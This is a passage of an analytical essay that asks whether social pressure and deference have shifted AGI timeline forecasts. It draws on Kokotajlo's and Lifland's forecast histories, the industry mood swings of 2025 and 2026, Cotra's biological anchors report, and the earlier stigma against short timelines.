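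Before that, his timelines had shortened quickly. The AI Futures Project infers medians of roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020 from probabilities he gave for 2040, and by November 2020 he was saying 2030. His median then dropped from 2029 to 2027 during 2022, the year he joined OpenAI. His new colleagues could have influenced him, but so could the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Lifland's record looks less random. Between 2021 and April 2025 he changed his median five times, always to an earlier date. (The table omits his mid-2024 median of 2035.) If each change had been equally likely to go either way, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of all five going in the same direction. Medians should also drift later as time passes without AGI, which makes the run more unusual. Someone who had seen the first few changes could reasonably have guessed the direction of the next one.

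Two of Lifland's explanations concern other people's timelines. In 2021, he was applying a rule of thumb that people in AI and AI safety are biased toward short timelines, or selected for having them. This correction helped produce his median of 2060, which he later abandoned. In mid-2024, he moved from 2038 to 2035. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had been "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".

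Lifland's account is a rare written admission that the people around a forecaster, as well as the evidence, changed his forecast. He doesn't say whether he made the three-year change because he was deferring to people he thought knew more or because he wanted to fit in. The change wasn't obviously a mistake, because his median was 2035 again in November 2025, after he had done much more work on the subject.

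The two men's dates were 31 years apart in 2021 and only three years apart in April 2025. They had good reasons to converge, since they worked on the same scenario and read the same evidence, but this makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. Other people also defer to them. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's timelines and sides with Lifland's later dates. His own forecast still spans a wide range. He gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge work a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

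Deference to other people has also pushed some of these forecasts later. Kokotajlo had to estimate how quickly AI's speedup of programmers in the labs was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the speedup doubled about every three and a half months. He used five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the growth was slower.

Forecasts depend heavily on personal judgement. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had lowered his estimate of how long a task AI must be able to complete, with 80% reliability, before it could replace a company's programmers. He cut it from three years of human work to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, as he then believed, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. He was responding to a real model, but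 nobody can say whether two years was the right amount to cut from the task length.

When three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date in August, he became somewhat more confident and called the methods independent, although he had chosen the important numbers for each. Lifland and colleagues admit in a note that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", though they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the numbers.

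Some changes in forecasts may be noise. In a comment on Kokotajlo and colleagues' April forecasts, Greenblatt first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After more careful thought, he decided he was close to Lifland, and said his views weren't very stable. If a specialist's forecast can change while he is writing about it, a shift of a few months doesn't mean much.

### The mood swings of 2025 and 2026

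Opinion across the industry changed direction twice in about a year. In early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, short timelines "swept the AI world" (Wiblin 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*). Altman announced that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By the second half of the year, many people were pessimistic again. Metaculus's forecast for a full form of AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033.

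In January 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gave several technical reasons for this. Companies had trained the reasoning models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. Enthusiasts hoped that the skill would carry over to messier work, such as organising an event, but it mostly didn't. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his own timelines. The models had also improved largely because they were allowed to think for longer, which costs money every time someone asks a question.

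That employee's change of mind is useful evidence against such pressure, because if labs punished people for predicting later dates, staff would be slow to adopt them, or at least to mention them to a podcast host. But he wasn't publicly named, so the remark doesn't show what he would have said in a meeting.

The mood was already changing again when Wiblin published his explanation. In October 2025, for example, Andrej Karpathy had dismissed AI agents as "slop" and said that making them work would take about a decade. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", comparing the tools to alien technology and their effect on his profession to an earthquake. Thousands of other programmers reacted similarly to Claude Opus 4.5, which could complete large projects without constant help.

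Karpathy went from pessimism to excitement when others did, but he and they had all used a new product in between, so his reversal isn't good evidence that he was following the crowd. A large change of mind is reasonable when something happens that a person thought very unlikely. His December remarks were also about programming, and Wiblin doesn't quote a new date for AGI from him. An agent that writes excellent code may still be far from doing everything that Karpathy had thought would take a decade.

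The general mood is harder to defend. Wiblin pays most attention to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on about 40 tests. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022, then two to three times faster from September 2024, with no slowdown in late 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in summer 2025, was almost exactly on the trend, but the public treated it as a failure. People who were unsure whether fast progress would last should have become slightly more confident as it continued, unless they had strong evidence to the contrary.

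Some of their evidence did not hold up. In January Wiblin argued that AI might soon cost more than the people it replaced, because it needed to think for so long, but by July he had largely withdrawn this claim. A Redwood Research analysis found that when AI succeeded at a task, it cost about 3% as much as a human, and that this share hadn't risen as tasks became longer. AI agents had also become useful without visible progress on continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job), which many pessimists had considered essential.

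Wiblin concluded that since 2021 the mood about AI has jumped up and down "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". This is the clearest sign of distortion in the record, but the distortion ran in both directions. That looks more like people overreacting to the latest news than a norm pushing everyone toward early dates.

The swings were also larger in conversation than in forecasts. After reviewing the first half of 2026, including what he called a 180-degree change in mood, Wiblin moved his own AGI forecast about one year earlier. He thought this was typical of people who follow the subject closely. Someone who compared the excitement at a party in October 2025 with the excitement at another in February 2026 would have overestimated how much people's forecasts had changed.

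### What a short record can't test

Accurate forecasts for one or two years don't show that someone's AGI date is right. People can agree about next year's test scores but disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who treats progress on such tests as a sign that AGI is approaching, and Ege Erdil, who thinks the tests are a much weaker guide.

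An exchange on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025) shows how long such a disagreement can remain untested. Dwarkesh Patel had lengthened his timelines after spending over a hundred hours trying to use language models to produce his show. He was willing to bet at even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Kokotajlo replied that he roughly agreed about taxes, but he gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job that well by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up its own development once it could replace programmers. On those numbers, their predictions would be similar for about three years and then diverge sharply, because their dates for learning on the job are four years apart.

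One year of accurate forecasts is weak evidence that a forecaster's AGI timeline is right. Suppose a forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 gave a 30% chance to the range in which a test score later fell, and one who expects it in 2045 gave that range a 25% chance. Someone who had trusted them equally should now place 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25), or about 55%, of their trust in the first forecaster. Several tests would help only if their results were independent, but scores on most AI tests rise together.

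The tests also measure the wrong skills for judging forecasts about AGI. AI is best at tasks that a computer can check, and people who disagree about AGI mainly disagree about other tasks. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where an AI manager hires staff, orders food and deals with officials. The AI ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and after two months the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Nobody has a good measure of whether AI is catching up on such work or falling further behind its progress in mathematics and code, and someone could have predicted every score in AI Digest's survey correctly without knowing which is happening.

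A group's forecasts can also be right for social reasons. Suppose two researchers see the same evidence, which suggests that AI will score 50% on a test next year. The first predicts 50%, but the second predicts 60% because her colleagues admire confidence in AI. She will look like the worse forecaster if the score turns out to be 45%, but the better one if it is 65%, even though she knew nothing the first researcher didn't.

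Progress beat most expectations throughout the period that Todd scored, so pressure to sound optimistic would have made forecasts more accurate. Testing for distortion requires a period when AI disappoints. Over the long run, forecasters who follow the evidence would be wrong about equally often in both directions, while those under pressure would keep predicting too much progress. Late 2025 felt like a disappointing period, but Epoch's index suggests it wasn't. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* called the social pressure hypothesis "worryingly difficult to properly falsify", and the record so far supports that view.

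### Which case is stronger

Lifland's account of mid-2024 and the industry's shifts in mood are better evidence that pressure distorted forecasts than the predictions that missed. Lifland's account shows that social influence can change a careful forecaster's date, and the shifts in mood show that many people can change their minds together without much reason. Both could be true even if everyone's forecasts of next year's test scores were accurate. However, the only social effect with a number attached is a shift of about three years, which may have had other causes. The Summit's leaders and LEAP's experts were 17 years apart, so influence on that scale would explain only a small part of the gap, unless it had affected the same people many times without their noticing.

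The best argument against distortion is that people with short timelines behaved as if they believed them. In AI Digest's survey, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 also predicted faster progress on specific tests during 2025, and their predictions scored about as well as everyone else's. People who were only repeating a fashionable date would have had less reason to predict faster progress on those tests, and if their judgement had been badly distorted, they would probably have scored worse. This is good evidence that social pressure did not make their near-term forecasts much worse, but weak evidence about whether it distorted their forecasts for 2030, because a person can be right about how fast AI is improving and still have picked up from friends the belief that four more years of improvement will be enough to reach human level.

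## How the pressure compares with the earlier stigma against short timelines

Lifland suspects that the people around him moved his AGI forecast earlier. If social pressure can do that, it could also have moved forecasts later when short timelines were unfashionable. Some people who already expected AGI soon before ChatGPT's release say they felt pressure to give later dates. How much we can learn from that about today's pressure depends on how similar the two are.

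### Fear of seeming weird

In August 2020, a scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, surveyed researchers in AI alignment and long-term strategy. One respondent later recalled worrying that giving honest probabilities might make them or the community seem a bit weird. They were putting 65% on things they expected many reputable effective altruists to put at 10%. They gave their real numbers anyway, and thought the survey was anonymous.

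The survey seems to have asked about catastrophes caused by AI rather than dates. But the same person had noticed a similar effect when discussing timelines with people who might find high probabilities off-putting. After two such conversations, they realised they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities for transformative AI within ten years.

One person's memories can't show how common this was. If many people had done the same, public forecasts should have been later than anonymous ones, but AI Impacts found that public statements gave earlier dates than surveys, by somewhat less than a decade. People who expect AI soon have more reason to talk about it, which could have hidden some reluctance, but any reluctance was too weak to make public predictions later overall.

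### The choices in Cotra's report

The best-known accusation of bias toward late dates concerns Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, often called "biological anchors". Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and she estimated when someone could afford that much. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

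Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, so the date depended partly on how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra's main source found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition test had halved every 16 months. For transformative AI, she assumed it would halve more slowly, about every two and a half years. She argued that researchers could aim directly at the image test, but couldn't do the same for transformative AI because nobody had built it yet. She admitted there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to make the rate faster instead. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that the same source had found faster progress for some other AI systems.

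In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander blames the late median mostly on Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Better algorithms actually made training about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra's estimate works out to 1.3 times and her source's to 1.7. On a multiplicative scale, her adjustment to the source's figure accounts for about 30% of the shortfall, and the source's own underestimate accounts for the rest.

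By a rough calculation, the adjustment moved Cotra's median from 2047 to 2052. According to Alexander, her numbers implied that the computation available for training, including the effect of better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. At her source's rate, it would have grown about 4.6-fold a year. Growth that takes 32 years at the slower rate takes 32 × log 3.6 / log 4.6, or about 27 years, at the faster one. This calculation ignores her expectation that spending would eventually grow more slowly. Even if stigma were the only reason for the adjustment, it would explain about five of the 20 years by which Alexander thinks the forecast was too late.

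A reader of Alexander's essay suspected that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's answer in advance. If she had started with faster algorithmic progress, the reader suggested, she might have changed something else to keep the date sounding reasonable. The reader attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not to deception. Alexander replied that he believed this less after looking into the report, because only one suitable study existed and Cotra had little freedom to choose another number. The reader answered that she could have reached an earlier date in other ways, since her 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened her timelines, and none of them was a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress.

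Kokotajlo remembers changing the settings in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. The model clearly left a lot of room to reach either earlier or later dates. Anyone who says Cotra picked her settings to reach a respectable date has to explain why Kokotajlo didn't pick his to reach an early one. He says that using the model changed his intuitions, rather than his intuitions shaping how he used the model, but Cotra could say the same, and nobody could check either claim.

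Cotra was also willing to publish a prediction that many forecasters would have found extreme, that training runs would cost $1 billion by 2025. One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed out that superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the largest in 2050 to cost only $300 million. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy had shown outsiders what it wanted to hear, for instance by holding a contest for critiques of its views and giving all the prize money to people who argued for later dates or lower risk. But superforecasters who wanted to agree with Open Philanthropy would have moved toward Cotra's figure, and theirs was far below it. Most of their error was probably an ordinary failure to foresee how fast AI would grow.

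### Who disapproved and what it cost

Senior scientists seem to have enforced much of the stigma before 2022. In the *Sam Altman* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Altman recalled that when OpenAI announced in late 2015 that it would work on AGI, an eminent scientist at a large industrial lab privately messaged reporters to say that OpenAI's people weren't very good and that talk of AGI was ridiculous. Altman didn't name the scientist, and he has an interest in telling a story about doubters he proved wrong. But if his account is accurate, an influential scientist tried to keep reporters from covering a rival lab because it took AGI seriously.

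Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, faced a milder version of the earlier stigma. In 2011 he gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028, and he told TIME in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both thought he was "pretty crazy". Hinton and Bengio were two of the most respected people in the field, and could damage a reputation more than most of the colleagues, forum users and party guests who reportedly look down on late forecasts today. Funders may be an exception, if Benson-Tilsen's account of his meetings is typical.

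The earlier critics belonged to a large profession in which many people rarely thought about AGI. A researcher who expected it soon could usually avoid ridicule by not mentioning it. Someone who expects AGI later will find it harder to keep quiet at a company whose stated purpose is to build it, where colleagues may ask for their forecast, as people asked Shah. The groups that might disapprove today are also much smaller, and their members often share employers, funders and friends, so they can spot a dissenter more easily. But a dissenter can leave these groups and still work in AI.

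Few published accounts from either period describe anyone losing a job or a grant over a predicted date for AGI. Legg won a prize for a doctoral thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence" and then worked at University College London, so universities didn't shut him out. However, he and Altman told their stories after much of the field had moved toward their views. A researcher who lost a post for predicting AGI by 2015, and turned out to be wrong, would be unlikely to get a magazine profile. The old stigma may therefore have done more harm than the surviving accounts show, and today's pressure may likewise be harming lab employees who can't speak publicly.

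### Where a dissenter could go

Someone with long timelines today can find agreement at most universities. Fortune (2025) reported that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading professional society, doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Their doubt was about methods rather than dates, but a researcher who expects AGI in 2060 would not seem eccentric to them.

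In 2012, people with short timelines also had places where others shared their view, but these were much smaller than the ones sceptics have now. LessWrong had published Legg's forecast the year before. DeepMind, which Legg and two others founded in 2010 to develop AGI, could offer jobs as well as agreement. Legg tells TIME that he often raised AGI's arrival and its dangers with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found the idea "completely bonkers". The company could therefore select people who were comfortable with early dates while most of the profession dismissed them. But a young researcher could not get the same standing from a forum or a two-year-old start-up that a sceptic can now get from a university department.

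By 2017, people with short timelines had a more respectable refuge, the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. That year, a researcher there ran an exercise in which staff drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. The organiser published the eight median dates in reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. They were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six of the eight were before 2040, while AI Impacts' survey of conference authors a year earlier had given a median of 2061. A newcomer to the institute with a date of 2034 would have been in the middle of the group.

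Some people with short timelines kept quiet for reasons other than stigma, though outsiders would have had no way to tell the difference. Another participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post remembered a private talk in 2018, hosted by people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The hosts took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared publicity would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

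Today's universities also offer less to some sceptics than DeepMind offered Legg, because DeepMind supported his work as well as his forecast. A researcher who expects AGI in 2050 and wants to spend the next 25 years preventing an AI takeover may find professors who agree with the date but aren't worried about a takeover. Funders who are worried may prefer shorter projects.

### How soon events expose a mistake

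Nobody could directly refute a 2012 forecast that AGI was 50 years away unless AGI arrived early. The median forecast in AI Impacts' surveys hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, though AI made great progress in those years.

Forecasts of early AGI lose credibility if their dates pass without it. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 20%. If 2030 passes without AGI, someone who had trusted them equally should place only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 20%, of their trust in the first. A norm that favours 2030 should therefore weaken within a few years if it is wrong, while a norm that favoured 2060 could have lasted most of a career.

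People can protect a norm of short timelines by moving the predicted date later. One sceptic of AGI by 2030 has warned that believers may just start saying 2035. Moving a date can be reasonable, but a group that always expects AGI in about five years and never loses confidence in its methods isn't learning from its failed predictions. Frequent model releases and published near-term forecasts make this failure to learn easier to notice now than it was in 2012.

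### Opposite pressures in one survey

The old stigma and the new pressure can exist at the same time in different groups. A professor may still lose credibility with colleagues by predicting AGI in 2028, while a lab employee may lose it by predicting 2060. Someone who moves between the two groups may adjust their stated forecast to suit each, giving a later date to academics and an earlier one to lab colleagues, much as the 2020 respondent adjusted theirs for people they expected to be sceptical.

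A survey that combines both groups could hide this completely. Suppose half the respondents work in labs and half in universities, and private forecasts in each group average 2050 with a standard deviation of 10 years. The accepted date is 2033 in the labs and 2067 in the universities. If everyone reports the date halfway between their private forecast and their group's accepted date, the results are as follows.

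| | Average answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers, everyone | 2050 | 10 years |
| Reported answers, labs | 2041.5 | 5 years |
| Reported answers, universities | 2058.5 | 5 years |
| Reported answers, everyone | 2050 | 9.9 years |

Nearly everyone has misreported their forecast, but the combined answers still have the right average and almost exactly the right spread. The spread is nearly right because conformity hides disagreement within each group, while the groups' opposite norms exaggerate the disagreement between them. A researcher who compared the groups would find a 17-year gap between people who privately agree.

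The average would also depend on who answered. If lab staff made up 20% of respondents one year and 50% the next, the average would fall from about 2055 to 2050 even if nobody changed their views or how they reported them.

These numbers are invented, and real surveys should be less vulnerable. AI Impacts notes that most surveys are anonymous, and that people usually decide whether to take part before they see the questions. The similar answers from different professions in LEAP are also evidence against strong opposing norms, but the panel included few frontier lab staff. Researchers would need to survey many more of these staff, and publish their answers separately, to find a norm confined to the labs.

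### Does one bias imply the other?

Even if stigma made forecasts too late before 2022, and people are no less anxious to fit in now, it doesn't follow that social pressure is making today's forecasts too early. The old stigma would need to have changed what people believed, not only what they were willing to say. Today's pressure would need to work in a similar way on the people whose forecasts others rely on, and be strong enough to outweigh both the new evidence and any remaining pressure toward longer timelines.

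There is little evidence for the first of these premises. The 2020 respondent's private forecast stayed the same, and Cotra's adjustment had a reasonable technical defence. Kokotajlo thought deference had turned a reluctance to name early dates into sincere belief in late ones. That is possible, but few people have described it happening to them. The premise about strength is also doubtful, because evidence about AI now arrives much faster than in 2012, and recent forecasts have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it.

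Stigma may once have kept forecast dates too late, so someone with short timelines could see their fall since 2022 as just a correction. Even if the fall began that way, it could have gone too far. A researcher who moved from 2060 to 2040 because the evidence improved could still have followed colleagues from 2040 to 2032.

Cotra's change of mind in 2022 fits all of these explanations. She said that most of the ten-year shift came from further thought and conversation, not from events in the world. It happened while very short timelines were spreading on LessWrong. The old stigma may have stopped holding her back, or the new pressure may have begun to influence her. She may also have found mistakes in her earlier reasoning, which would have moved her date in the same direction.
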